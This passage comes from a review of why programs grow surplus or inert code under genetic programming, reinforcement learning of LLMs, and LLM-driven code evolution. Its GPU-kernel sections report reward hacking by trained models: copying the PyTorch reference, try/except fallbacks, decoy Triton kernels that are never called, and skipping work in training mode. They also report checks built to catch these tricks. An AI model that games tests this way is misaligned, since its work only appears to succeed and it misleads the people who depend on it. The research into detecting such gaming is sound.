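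The rule predicts that rewarding correct answers would at first make code more common in the first model and less common in the second, and both changes occurred. Later in training, code became less common in the first model too, as its plain-language answers improved. The covariance has to be recalculated as the model changes.

Shao and colleagues also tried rewarding an answer only if it contained the word "python". After 20 training steps, more than 99% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained it. The starting covariance was 0.65 · 0.35, or about 0.23, nearly ten times the guard's in the example. A checker that rewards a marker creates the same strong pressure, which helps explain decoy code such as GPU routines that a program defines but never calls.

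*Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar pattern across several areas of mathematics, where the ways of reasoning with the highest success rates became more common after reinforcement learning.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experimental test of the rule in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models to add and subtract decimals, using a checker that accepted any answer that was correct or contained a chosen phrase. For each phrase, they measured the starting frequency and the "conditional advantage", which is the average advantage of answers containing the phrase when only correct answers are rewarded. Since advantages average zero, multiplying these two numbers gives the covariance between the phrase and correctness. In the guard example, the conditional advantage is 0.60 − 0.54 = 0.06, so the covariance is again 0.4 · 0.06 = 0.024.

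A phrase's effect depended on how common it was at the start and whether it went with right or wrong answers. Common phrases that went with wrong answers made accuracy collapse, while those that went with right answers only kept it from improving fully. Rare phrases spread if they went with right answers and faded if they went with wrong ones.

The simple rule doesn't easily explain why the phrases faded. The checker rewarded every answer that contained them, so they covaried positively with the actual reward and should have spread. They may have faded because an update to a neural network also changes the probability of similar outputs. Answers that resembled the rewarded ones but lacked the exact phrase mostly failed, and the penalty on them may have outweighed the reward.

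A second caution is that the rule is a safer guide to the direction of strong trends than to the size of the change at each step. If *z* is the logarithm of an output's probability, the rule gives a formula for the change in entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over different outputs. *No Free Lunch* (2025) derives this formula under idealised assumptions. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared the covariance with measured changes in entropy from step to step and found mostly weak correlations, perhaps because real training uses a different optimiser from the one in the theory.

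### How GRPO distributes a reward

GRPO, the common training algorithm introduced earlier, turns test results into an update in four steps.

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0.
2. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight programs pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so a passing program has an advantage of 1.73 and a failing one −0.58.
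3. Every token in an answer receives the advantage of the whole answer, divided by the number of tokens in that answer.
4. The algorithm raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. A safeguard called clipping stops the push once a token's probability has changed by a set proportion, often 20%.

If all eight programs pass, every advantage is zero, so further training on a task the model always passes neither encourages nor discourages clutter. When only one program in eight passes, its advantage is 2.65, and training reinforces any clutter in that program as strongly as it reinforces the code that solved the problem. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the division by the standard deviation as a bias towards tasks that are very easy or very hard for the model.

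Liu and colleagues identify another bias in GRPO's division by length. Suppose two programs pass with an advantage of 1, one with 100 tokens and the other with 400. Each token of the short program gets a push of 0.01 and each token of the long one 0.0025, so training favours shorter correct answers. If both programs fail with an advantage of −1, the short one gets the stronger penalty per token, so training favours longer incorrect answers. Liu and colleagues removed both divisions in a variant called Dr. GRPO, which stopped wrong answers from growing ever longer and maintained reasoning performance. They also found the division by length in several popular implementations of PPO, an older algorithm, including some code that predates GRPO.

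How much this bias lengthens answers overall is less clear. If length is unrelated to passing, the effects cancel because short answers gain more from success but lose more from failure, and the advantages in each group add up to zero. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the effect in GRPO as minor because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance, but finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm. However, *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that models trained with a simpler method produced longer outputs when the training used both right and wrong answers than when it used only right ones.

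None of this shows that the programs contain more inert parts. These studies measured whole responses to mathematics problems, in which most of the text is reasoning. A model could reason at length and then write a concise function. *Beyond Passing Tests* notes that no study known to its author had directly measured whether verbose reasoning leads to verbose code. The bias also favours shorter programs among those that pass, so it might reduce surplus code in the programs that people accept.

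### Random rewards and existing habits

A reward decided by a coin toss has zero covariance with every feature of an answer, so the rule predicts that no habit will spread except by chance. But when Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, the share of its answers containing Python rose from 65% to as much as 95.6%. In this experiment, mentioned earlier, random rewards also raised the model's accuracy by 21.4 points but did little for Llama and OLMo models.

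Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open in the first version of their paper, but in the 2026 revision they attribute the effect to clipping. With a clipping limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 80% can rise to 96% before clipping stops the increase, whereas a token at 2% can rise only to 2.4%. Likely tokens have more room to grow, so even a meaningless reward can strengthen what the model already tends to do. When the researchers disabled clipping in three different ways, random rewards no longer produced a reliable rise in code use or accuracy, and results varied widely between runs. In the revision, they add that such large gains need not reflect any improvement in ability.

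Chen and colleagues dispute this account. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. A Llama model trained on a stronger reasoning model's answers also improved. They argue that random rewards do less damage to a model that already answers most questions correctly, so strong models are more likely to improve.

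Other critics doubt the accuracy gains themselves. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes them to test questions that leaked into the training data. According to *Checking the Checkers*, which summarises the debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 benchmark questions from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a benchmark without such leaks, *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found only a marginal improvement, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random.

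Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that the original paper understated the model's accuracy before training. This can easily happen. Liu and colleagues found that the untrained model scored 50.6% on the benchmark with its standard prompt template and 69.0% with no template. Some of the gain from training may therefore have come from learning to handle the prompt template.

The two camps disagree mostly about accuracy. They are closer on the question that matters for surplus code, which is whether a habit can spread when the reward does not favour it. Chen and colleagues also found that, under random rewards, clipping concentrated the model's probability on fewer outputs, and that without clipping the outputs became more varied. In the logic-puzzle experiment from *Mirage or Method?*, however, random rewards did not significantly change code use.

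If clipping does work this way, it favours whichever habit is already more common. In the guard example, a push towards the guard could raise its share only to 48%, but a push towards leaving it out could raise that option from 60% to 72%. A redundant check that most of a model's programs already contain might become nearly universal without increasing the reward, and a rarer one might disappear. This prediction extrapolates to code from one habit in mathematics answers, and no experiment has tested it.

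### Which causes of bloat carry over

Hitchhiking has the clearest counterpart in reinforcement learning. Since every token in a passing program shares the same reward, training reinforces a useless line as much as the line that solves the problem. *TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this difficulty in models that plan a GPU program and then write it, where a single reward cannot separate a good plan from a small mistake in the code. Separate rewards for the plan and the code produced more accurate and faster programs than one shared reward did. This supports the view that shared rewards reinforce the wrong parts of an answer, although the researchers did not count inert code.

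As in genetic programming, hitchhiking explains why useless code persists better than it explains why such code grows. A line unrelated to success appears in failing programs as often as in passing ones, so its rewards and penalties cancel over many attempts. It can spread steadily only if it tends to appear alongside something that helps, as the guard does in careful attempts. Otherwise its share drifts by chance, because in any one group of eight programs it may appear mostly in those that passed.

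Langdon and Poli's "fitness causes bloat" theory is much weaker for reinforcement learning, because it relies on long programs being far more numerous than short ones with the same score. The reweighting formula depends on the total probability that the model gives to padded versions, however many there are. If that probability starts at 40% and padding has no effect on the tests, it stays at 40%. Some training recipes also penalise the model for drifting away from its original probabilities, which keeps habits that don't affect the score near their starting level. A bonus for entropy could make the theory relevant again, because it rewards the model for spreading probability over many different programs, and most possible programs are long. That, too, is an inference from the mathematics.

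Three other theories (crossover bias, removal bias and Luke's theory of modification depth) depend on random changes to existing program trees, so they do not apply to a model that writes each program from scratch. Protection from crossover does not apply either. Without crossover, every copy in Nordin and Banzhaf's formula survives intact, so adding inert code brings no benefit.

That changes when an agent edits the same code repeatedly. In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to revise GPU programs over several turns, and credited each turn with its own reward plus the rewards of all later turns. Under this scheme, a first draft that still works after later edits gets more credit than an equally good draft that a later edit breaks. Training could therefore favour code that is hard to break, much as crossover does.

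Padding alone would offer little protection, because a model chooses where to edit, whereas crossover changes code at random locations. A model is more likely to protect working code by writing a new function beside the old one instead of changing it. The old function keeps working for any code that still calls it, and becomes inert once nothing does. It is not known whether training strengthens this habit. That would depend on how often edits break working code and how much reward the agent loses when they do.

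## Programs evolved by language models

In evolutionary coding agents, a language model replaces the random operators of genetic programming, but the system still selects programs by score. Programs grow in some of these systems and stay the same size in others. But most studies have measured only length, and a longer program doesn't necessarily contain more inert code.

### Growth in 121 recorded runs

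Pelleriti and colleagues built EvoTrace, a dataset of 121 runs that records every program along with its parent, its score and the prompt that produced it. The runs used four frameworks (OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve) and five language models. Six of the 16 tasks were mathematical problems in Python, such as packing circles into a square, and the other ten were C++ problems from programming contests. Each run lasted 100 iterations, and the runs produced 10,672 different programs in total.

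On the mathematics tasks, the best program at the end of a run was typically 1.33 times as long as the starting program, while on the contest tasks the median ratio was about 1.0. The best mathematics program was typically six successful edits away from the starting program, so it grew by about 5% per edit. This growth is modest compared with that in Langdon's long runs of genetic programming, but the line of descent is also much shorter, so surplus code has less time to build up.

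Much of the growth was probably useful. The contest runs started from large programs, and the models revised these without lengthening them, so the models do not always add more than they remove. Some mathematics runs started from almost nothing, and in one of them a single edit replaced a three-line stub with a 127-line optimiser and raised the score. The number of numerical constants grew to 1.70 times its starting value, faster than the number of lines, so the new code contained many settings such as step sizes and iteration counts.

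Some of the later code may still have been unnecessary. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of mathematics runs and tuned only their constants, with 24 trials per program. For 13 of the 15 programs they compared with the end of the run, tuning matched or beat the run's final best score. In one run, 100 iterations reached a score of 0.521, while a tuned program from the middle of that run reached 0.886. Any structure added later in those 13 runs was not needed to reach the final score, although it may still have contributed to the score of the program that contained it.

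### Lines that come back and components that stay

About 30% of the lines that models added in EvoTrace repeated lines that had been deleted earlier in the program's chain of ancestors. The median gap between deletion and return was five iterations. In one run, a model changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988. The old line returned four iterations later, was deleted again, and then returned a second time.

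The main text describes the returning lines behind the 30% figure as exact copies, but according to an appendix, the figure also includes lines that differ from a deleted line only in their numbers, as well as changes to comments and spacing. The share rose during 118 of the 121 runs, but some rise is expected because the number of deleted lines that a new line can match keeps growing.

This cycling wastes effort but does not cause bloat, because a line that is repeatedly added and removed does not accumulate. Surplus code builds up when a model adds a new component and leaves the old one in place. Pelleriti and colleagues call such an edit "composition" and the removal of a code path, phase or feature "pruning". These are two of the nine types of edit that a language model identified in the traces. Its labels were in substantial agreement with those of a human who independently labelled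 200 edits.

Most of the search went into tuning constants and refining existing routines. Composition edits, which add a component and keep the old ones, were 1.21 times as common among the ancestors of the final best programs as among all edits. The paper does not list pruning among the edit types overrepresented there. The edit labels do not show whether the old components still did anything afterwards.

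Deleting code can coincide with a higher score. In a run on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible, one edit deleted the program's final optimisation phase, and the score rose by 0.067. But the edit also changed the number of restarts, the length of each search and the cooling schedule, so the deleted phase may have been useless, harmful or even slightly helpful.

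Deleting only the phase and rescoring the program would have distinguished between these possibilities. EvoReplay, the software that accompanies the dataset, can restore a recorded program and its evaluator, and the paper lists removing components as one of its uses. The paper's experiments instead tune constants and repeat prompts, so they do not measure what share of any program is inert.

### Bloat control in LLM-Meta-SR

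Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Meta-SR*, identify bloat as a problem in code evolved by language models. One co-author, Banzhaf, developed the effective-fitness formula with Nordin. LLM-Meta-SR improves genetic programming's selection operator, which decides which programs become parents. A language model writes candidate operators as Python functions. To score each function, the system uses it in short runs of genetic programming that search for formulas to fit four datasets. The score is the average R² of the resulting formulas on held-out data, where 1 is a perfect fit.

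In each generation, the model writes 20 new operators, 19 by combining two parents and one by modifying the best operator so far. When length was not controlled, the average operator grew over the generations while the best score stagnated. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to language models' tendency to write overly long or intricate code, which they say leads to "redundant or non-functional logic". However, they measured length in lines and tokens, which does not separate code that works from code that does nothing.

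They use two remedies together. The prompt asks for at most 30 lines, not counting blank lines and comments. Because models do not always obey, the system also considers length when it decides which operators survive. One operator dominates another if it scores at least as well and is no longer. Each operator then receives

*s*(*j*) = −Σ sim(*i*, *j*),

where the sum runs over every operator *i* that dominates operator *j*, and sim(*i*, *j*) measures how similar their code is. The operators with the highest values survive.

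Suppose a 40-line operator and an 80-line operator both score 0.84 and their code has a similarity of 0.9. The longer one receives a penalty of 0.9 for being a padded near-copy. If the longer one scored 0.85, the shorter one would no longer dominate it, and the penalty would disappear. Parsimony pressure, by contrast, penalizes every extra line even when the longer program is better.

Four comparisons isolate the effect of these remedies reasonably well. Zhang and colleagues switched off a separate feature that pairs parents with complementary strengths in all four. They ran each comparison with and without expert advice in the prompt about what makes a good selection operator. The table gives median results for the best operators.

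| Model and prompt | With bloat control | Without bloat control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini, with advice | 43 lines, score 0.84 | 80 lines, score 0.84 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, no advice | 41 lines, score 0.75 | 222 lines, score 0.75 |
| GPT-5 Mini, with advice | 50 lines, score 0.85 | 124 lines, score 0.85 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no advice | 36 lines, score 0.81 | 211 lines, score 0.80 |

Operators evolved without bloat control were roughly two to six times as long as those evolved with it and scored no better. This is good evidence that the extra length was unnecessary, but weaker evidence that the extra lines were inert, because the short operators are different programs, not trimmed versions of the long ones. Every line of a 200-line operator might contribute to its result, even if a 40-line operator does the same job more directly.

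The samples are also small. Most settings had three runs, code length varied widely between runs, and the 222-line figure comes from the only run in its setting that finished within 24 hours. The researchers did not test the two remedies separately. Even with both, the best operators exceeded the 30-line limit requested in the prompt.

Expert advice also limited growth. Without bloat control, removing the advice lengthened GPT-4.1 Mini's operators from 80 lines to 222, while the score fell from 0.84 to 0.75. Without guidance on which approach works, a model may keep adding alternatives, but the experiment did not test this.

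### Inert and dormant code in evolved operators

The code that Zhang and colleagues print for several operators does contain inert parts. One operator appears together with both of its parents, and all three have a fallback for the case where the main loop selects nothing. Simplified, the child's version works like this:

```python
while len(chosen) < 50 and tries < 750:
    tries += 1
    rows = random_rows()
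    if rows in seen:
        continue
    seen.add(rows)
    chosen.append(best_formula(rows))

if not chosen:
    chosen = random_formulas()
```

On the first pass, `seen` is empty, so the loop always selects a formula. `chosen` therefore can't be empty when the program reaches the fallback, so the last line never runs. Both parents contain the same unnecessary fallback, and the model kept it when it combined them. The child also stores the size of the population in a variable that it never uses. One parent needs that variable, but the other also stores it without using it.

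These fragments are a clear case of hitchhiking, but they make up only three of the program's roughly 42 statements. The paper prints this family to show how a model blends the settings of two parents, so the family is not a random sample of evolved code. It also does not show that selection favoured the fallback, because a model trained on human code may write such precautions without any evolution.

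Omni, the best operator from the main experiments, contains a dormant fault. It divides part of the training data into 25 consecutive blocks of at least seven rows and looks for the formula with the lowest error on each block. If a block were empty, the code would assign every formula an infinite error. All formulas would then tie, and a tie-break meant to favour simplicity would pick the simplest one, however badly it fit.

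The printed code leaves at least one block empty when a dataset has 168 or fewer training rows. With 100 training rows, ten of the 25 blocks would be empty. The smallest dataset used during evolution had 240 rows, 192 of them for training, so the fault could not affect any operator's score. Zhang and colleagues found the fault by reading the code, and a repaired version performed better on small datasets.

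This fault resembles Nordin and Banzhaf's local introns. Evolved programs can also fail outside their tests for other reasons. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored contest programs on private tests, two of the four frameworks had overfitted on at least 30% of their scored problems. One OpenEvolve run improved its public score but lost 1,995 rating points on the private tests. Rescoring alone cannot show whether a dormant branch or a badly fitted constant caused such a loss.

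### Growth that selection does not explain

The size equation from genetic programming leaves out any tendency of the edits themselves to lengthen programs, which a language model may well have. The full form of Price's theorem has a second term for this:

expected change in mean length = Cov(*ℓ*, *w*) / *w̄* + E[*w* · *d*] / *w̄*.

Here *ℓ* is a program's length, *w* is the number of offspring it leaves, *w̄* is the average of *w*, and *d* is the average change in length from the program to its offspring. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of the edits. In the earlier example of four programs, selection alone raised the average length from 20 to about 23.3. If each edit also added two nodes, the average would reach about 25.3. If all four programs had the same score and left equally many offspring, selection would not change the average, but the edits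 would still raise it by two nodes per generation.

van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues (2025), in *Code Evolution Graphs*, provide some evidence that edits contribute. They tracked the size and structure of programs from LLaMEA, which in its basic form repeatedly revises a single parent, and from Evolution of Heuristics, which keeps four parents and produces 20 offspring at a time. The programs were meant to solve general optimisation problems, pack items into bins, or guide a search for short routes through a set of cities. Token counts tended to rise over LLaMEA runs, especially with GPT-4o.

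More complex programs tended to score better on the optimisation and bin-packing tasks. On the route-finding task, simpler programs tended to score better, but complexity still rose with the number of evaluations. The models' edits are a more likely cause of that rise than selection for score, which would not be expected to produce it. This evidence is only suggestive, because none of the measured features correlated strongly with score in the Evolution of Heuristics runs on this task.

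The positive correlations on the other tasks do not show that complexity helped. If programs become both longer and better during a run, length and score will correlate even if one changed line caused the improvement and the added length is useless. The correlations also differed between models. On the optimisation task, more deeply nested programs tended to do better with GPT-4-Turbo but worse with GPT-4o.

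LLM-Meta-SR offers a more direct indication. In its runs without bloat control, the system picked parents almost at random, requiring only that the two have different scores. The offspring replaced all the old operators except the best one. High-scoring operators therefore had little advantage in becoming parents, but the code still grew to between 80 and 222 lines. In genetic programming, by contrast, bloat disappeared when Tackett picked parents at random.

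This suggests that the model's edits were a major source of the growth, although there was some selection. The system discarded operators that crashed or ran too slowly, always kept the best operator, and used it for the only mutation in each generation. The prompt also included the parents' scores, so the model could borrow more from the better parent. These selection pressures were still much weaker than those in ordinary genetic programming.

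### What models do without any selection

If language models lengthened every program they edited, repeated edits without selection should produce steady growth. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) ran 150 chains of 300 edits and accepted every valid program, whatever it did. The programs controlled an agent on a grid and were written in a small language with commands such as "turn left" and tests such as "is there a wall ahead?". Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite made all the edits, starting from three programs and following 50 wordings of the instruction.

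Most chains kept returning to programs they had already visited. To compare structures, Gurkan and colleagues reduced each program to a skeleton, which keeps the shape of the tree but replaces commands and tests with placeholders. The median chain visited about 10 different skeletons in 300 edits, compared with about 143 for random mutation from genetic programming. Programs with the same skeleton have the same number of nodes, so a chain with 10 skeletons can have at most 10 different sizes, which means most of these chains cannot have grown steadily.

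The number of skeletons a chain visited depended on both the prompt's wording and the model. Chains averaged 1.7 skeletons when the prompt asked for "a small mutation" and 140 when it asked for "exploratory modifications". In one chain, Claude Sonnet 4 visited only one skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning visited up to 225. Greater variety leaves plenty of room for programs to grow, but the study did not measure length, so it does not show whether they did.

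Many chains ended up alternating between two programs, with each edit undoing the previous one. This resembles the returning lines in EvoTrace and suggests that cycling, too, comes from the model and can happen without selection.

These results are compatible with the growth in LLM-Meta-SR because the instructions were so different. Unlike a request for a small change, a request to combine the strengths of two programs and improve on both gives a model a reason to add code. It also supplies twice as much code to draw on. The tendency to add code may therefore depend on being asked for an improvement. Studies of agents that repeatedly extend a repository are also relevant, since the agents are asked to add something with every new requirement.

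The experiment could also have shown how language models treat inert code. The largest of the three randomly generated starting programs contains a test that has no effect: the agent checks for a wall to its right, then moves forward whether or not there is one. Unlike a random operator, a language model could recognise this and simplify the code. Gurkan and colleagues compared the programs' structure but not their behaviour, so their results do not show whether the models removed such code or kept it.

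### The missing control

The clearest way to separate the effects of selection from the model's habits is to run the same search twice, once choosing parents by score and once choosing them at random. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) already provides most of what this comparison needs. In its "sequential conditioned sampling", a model writes 20 programs. Before the model writes each program of the next generation, the system shows it three programs chosen at random from those that ran successfully. A trial lasts ten generations. Scores do not affect which programs the model sees, but the researchers keep the best program at the end.

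This simple method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of nine mathematics problems with the same budget of $20 per problem. An even simpler method, which sampled programs independently without parents, did so on four. Both methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten contest problems. Selecting parents by score is evidently not essential for good results on these tasks. But the comparison covered only scores, so it doesn't show whether ShinkaEvolve's programs were longer or contained more surplus code.

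This experiment would need some changes to study bloat. Gideoni and colleagues include each earlier program's score in the prompt, which lets the model imitate the better ones and so reintroduces selection. Hiding the scores, or shuffling them between programs, would prevent this. Both searches would also need to use the same model, prompts, starting programs and edit format. The edit format could matter because a model that rewrites a whole file can drop old code each time, while one that submits a small change leaves the rest untouched. ShinkaEvolve works partly through small changes, whereas the simple methods write complete programs.

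If programs grew equally fast in both searches, the model's edits would explain the growth. If they grew only when score determined the parents, selection would explain it, as in genetic programming. The independently sampled programs would show how much surplus code the model writes without a search. In each case, the experimenters would also have to delete parts of the finished programs and rescore them, since useful additions can lengthen a program under either method of choosing parents.

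Part of the answer may be available without a new search. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 prompts that had led to a new best program and ran each of them ten more times to see whether the improvements were repeatable. Comparing the lengths of these new programs with those of their parents would give an estimate of *d*, the length that an edit typically adds before selection acts. A fair estimate would also need prompts from the rest of each run, because all 36 came from successful steps, which may have involved unusually large additions.

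## Training on GPU kernels: routines written but never run

The clearest case of training that produces inert code involves GPU kernels, small programs that each perform one basic operation, such as multiplying two matrices, in many parallel threads on a graphics processor. Kernels account for most of the running time of large language models. Yu, Zang and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* that kernel quality often affects speed and cost more than the hardware's peak performance does.

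Few programmers write kernels well, so models have little good code to imitate. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) compares a public collection of 96 million Python samples with KernelBook, a set of about 18,000 programs paired with kernels. Reinforcement learning gets around this shortage because a computer can run and time a kernel and check its output against a trusted program's.

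### What KernelBench asks for

Most of this research uses KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 tasks. Each task supplies a reference program written in PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning that already contains fast kernels for common operations. The model has to write a version that uses its own kernels and gives the same outputs, preferably in less time. Level 1 has 100 single operations, level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations that one kernel can often combine, and level 3 has 50 complete neural networks. Models write the kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming language, or in Triton, a simpler language embedded in Python.

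An evaluator runs both programs on random inputs. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, turned the result into this score:

*S* = 0.3 · *C* + *C* · (*T*_ref / *T*_new).

Here *C* is 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise, and *T*_ref and *T*_new are the running times of the reference and the new program. A kernel with wrong outputs earns 0. A correct kernel that runs at half the speed of PyTorch earns 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. A program that just runs the PyTorch reference earns 0.3 + 1 = 1.3, so without further rules it beats a newly written kernel that is correct but slower than PyTorch. Slow kernels were common. Before training, the best of many attempts by QwQ-32B, the model from which Kevin was trained, averaged 0.53 times PyTorch's speed, with failures counted as zero.

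### Models that returned the reference program

In early experiments, Baronio and colleagues often saw a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, take this shortcut. Sometimes it copied the PyTorch code. Sometimes it put a faulty CUDA kernel in a `try` block and the PyTorch version in the `except` block, so the program fell back on PyTorch and passed. In other cases, it wrote a class containing a CUDA kernel, then redefined the class as an empty extension of the reference program. In Python the later definition replaces the earlier one, so the CUDA code never ran.

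GRPO gives rare successes the largest advantage, so it strongly reinforces such shortcuts when honest attempts fail. Baronio and colleagues point out that a model probably earns rewards only by cheating if it cannot yet write working kernels.

The researchers switched to the larger QwQ-32B, but it also took a shortcut. On level 2, it wrote kernels for the simple steps and left the one that needed the most computation, such as a convolution, to PyTorch. The researchers therefore gave zero reward to any program that used PyTorch's ready-made operations or contained `try`, `except` or `pass`, the Python keyword for an empty block. The final training run raised the share of tasks solved from 56% to 82%, and the average speed from 0.53 to 1.10 times PyTorch's.

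These bans are crude. A ban on `try` and `except` would penalise sensible precautions, such as the parcel function's guard against a missing rate, as well as cheating.

### A required marker and the kernels that satisfied it

A checker can also require some sign that the model has written a kernel. In *AutoTriton*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter coding model to imitate worked examples (supervised fine-tuning), then applied GRPO. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it passed the tests and an automatic check recognised it as Triton code, and 0 otherwise. Speed did not affect the reward.

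Every Triton kernel begins with the marker `@triton.jit`. The researchers counted how many answers lacked it across the 100 tasks of KernelBench level 1 and the 166 tasks of another benchmark, TritonBench-T.

| Version of the model | KernelBench level 1 | TritonBench-T |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10 | 66 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 4 | 4 |
| Then reinforcement learning, tests only | 25 | 18 |
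| Then reinforcement learning, tests and Triton check | 6 | 5 |

Rewarding passed tests alone drove the model back towards plain PyTorch, and the Triton check prevented most of that. But the check could not establish that the kernel did anything. Some answers included a kernel and still did all the work in PyTorch. In simplified form, one such program looks like this:

```python
@triton.jit
def relu_add_kernel(x_ptr, bias_ptr, n, BLOCK: tl.constexpr):
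    ...  # a full kernel for the last two steps below

class ModelNew(nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        x = self.conv(x)
        x = torch.relu(x)
        return x + self.bias
```

Nothing calls `relu_add_kernel`, so deleting it would not change the program's output, but the program would lose its reward. That makes the kernel decoy code. A decoy is also safer for the model to write than a real kernel. Triton compiles a kernel only when a program first launches it, so most mistakes in an uncalled kernel can't make a test fail.

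Li and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without the supervised stage. The reward still rose, but they report that most answers followed this decoy pattern. This is the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning can spread decoys, because this model had not first imitated kernel examples. However, they also report that these answers often broke Triton's basic syntax and defaulted to PyTorch. The majority may therefore include programs with no kernel at all, and Li and colleagues do not count decoys separately.

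A decoy kernel can also run. In the TritonRL project, Woo and colleagues show a program in which PyTorch multiplies the matrices and a Triton kernel only copies data. In another example, a function named `groupnorm_kernel` should normalise groups of numbers. It loads the input, computes squares that it never uses, and writes the input back unchanged. The function's name is misleading, so this is also concealed code.

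### How common the decoys were

Woo and colleagues built a stricter check with three parts. One program looks for the Triton marker, and another looks for calls to the kernel and for PyTorch operations that do the kernel's work. A large language model then judges whether the kernel implements the task. They applied the check to 1,000 programs from each model, ten for each of the 100 level 1 tasks.

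Compared with the general models they were trained from, AutoTriton and KernelLLM, both specialised for Triton, produced more programs that had the right syntax but failed the check of what the kernel did. They also produced a larger share of valid programs. Both can increase because fine-tuning teaches a model to include the kernel marker, which turns some programs with no kernel into programs with an inadequate one.

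The next table gives the percentage of tasks for which at least one of ten programs was correct, with and without the check of what the kernel does. "Imitation" means supervised fine-tuning on kernels.

| Model | Training on kernels | Level 1, without check | Level 1, with check | Level 2, without check | Level 2, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 25 | 23 | 56 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 74 | 69 | 79 | 14 |
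| KernelLLM | Imitation | 34 | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| AutoTriton | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 87 | 57 | 94 | 1 |
| TritonRL, first stage | Imitation | 60 | 54 | 67 | 13 |
| TritonRL, final | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 81 | 78 | 77 | 23 |

On level 1, AutoTriton loses 30 points under the stricter check, while the general models lose only a few. On level 2, its score collapses from 94% to 1%, but the scores of general models with no special training on kernels collapse too. Leaving the hard part of a long task to PyTorch is evidently common among models, so AutoTriton's training cannot be the only reason for its collapse.

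The effect of training is clearer when the models compared share a starting point. On level 2, the model from which AutoTriton was trained produced at least one valid program for 49% of tasks, but AutoTriton did so for only 11%. When Woo and colleagues trained the same starting model with their own method, which included the stricter check, the figure rose to 86%. The two methods also used different training examples, so the check may not explain the whole difference.

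These figures overstate the amount of inert code. A program also fails the stricter check if its kernel does minor work that affects the output, such as adding a constant after PyTorch has done the convolution.

Liu and colleagues used a narrower measure in the Dr. Kernel project, counting a program as cheating if it launched no Triton kernel at all. They found that about 10% of the released AutoTriton model's programs on level 1 did this. Even this figure may include programs that contain no kernel, and AutoTriton's developers had counted six answers without the marker on the same 100 tasks. The share of programs with an uncalled kernel could therefore be well below 10%.

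In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the program defines a kernel for a normalisation step as a decoy and never calls it. The program also checks `self.training`, PyTorch's setting for training mode, and skips the real computation when the setting is on. PyTorch turns it on by default, so the program appeared faster than it was. The skipped computation is dormant code because it would run only when the setting is off.

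### A check that records the kernels a program launches

Liu and colleagues fixed the problem by checking what a program does when it runs instead of what its text contains. Their training system modifies Triton's kernel launcher to record each launch. It runs every program with `self.training` on and off, and marks the program as incorrect if it launches no Triton kernel in either mode, so a decoy kernel that is never called earns no reward.

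To test the check, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model with and without it. The model had first been trained to imitate kernels written by GPT-5. At intervals they measured the share of its level 2 programs that were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch, excluding cheating programs from both runs. This share stopped improving after about 50 training steps without the check, but kept rising and ended higher with it. The unchecked run probably stalled because cheating became the easiest source of reward, but the comparison measures only genuine successes, not the number of decoys in that run.

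Liu and colleagues did count cheating in a larger model trained with the check. On level 2, the share of programs that cheated fell from about 20% at the start of reinforcement learning to about 3%. On level 1, the finished model cheated in 1.7% of cases, compared with 10% for AutoTriton. The initial 20% came from earlier training stages, so in this case reinforcement learning reduced cheating that was already present.

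Other teams try to detect decoys by reading the code. Tehrani and colleagues, who trained GPT-5 to write Triton, list "forgotten kernels" that a program defines but never invokes, kernels whose output the program ignores, and kernels that return their input unchanged. Their system analyses whether the program can reach each kernel and asks a language model to judge suspicious cases. This method can mistake a kernel for reachable if the call to it sits in a branch that never runs, an error that recording launches avoids. But a kernel that only copies data would pass a launch check, because it does launch.

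Some kernels do run but contribute almost nothing to speed. In one program, a Triton kernel added up some numbers while PyTorch did everything else, and the kernel accounted for 0.014% of the GPU's running time. Liu and colleagues call this lazy optimisation. The kernel isn't inert, since the program needs the sum.

To discourage such kernels, the researchers added the share of GPU time spent in the model's own kernels to the reward. They also filtered the training data by this share, always discarding programs below 30% and always keeping those above 40%. Between those limits, the chance of being kept rose linearly, so a program at 35% had an even chance. A kernel that copies a little data would usually fall below the threshold too, although the researchers did not test this.

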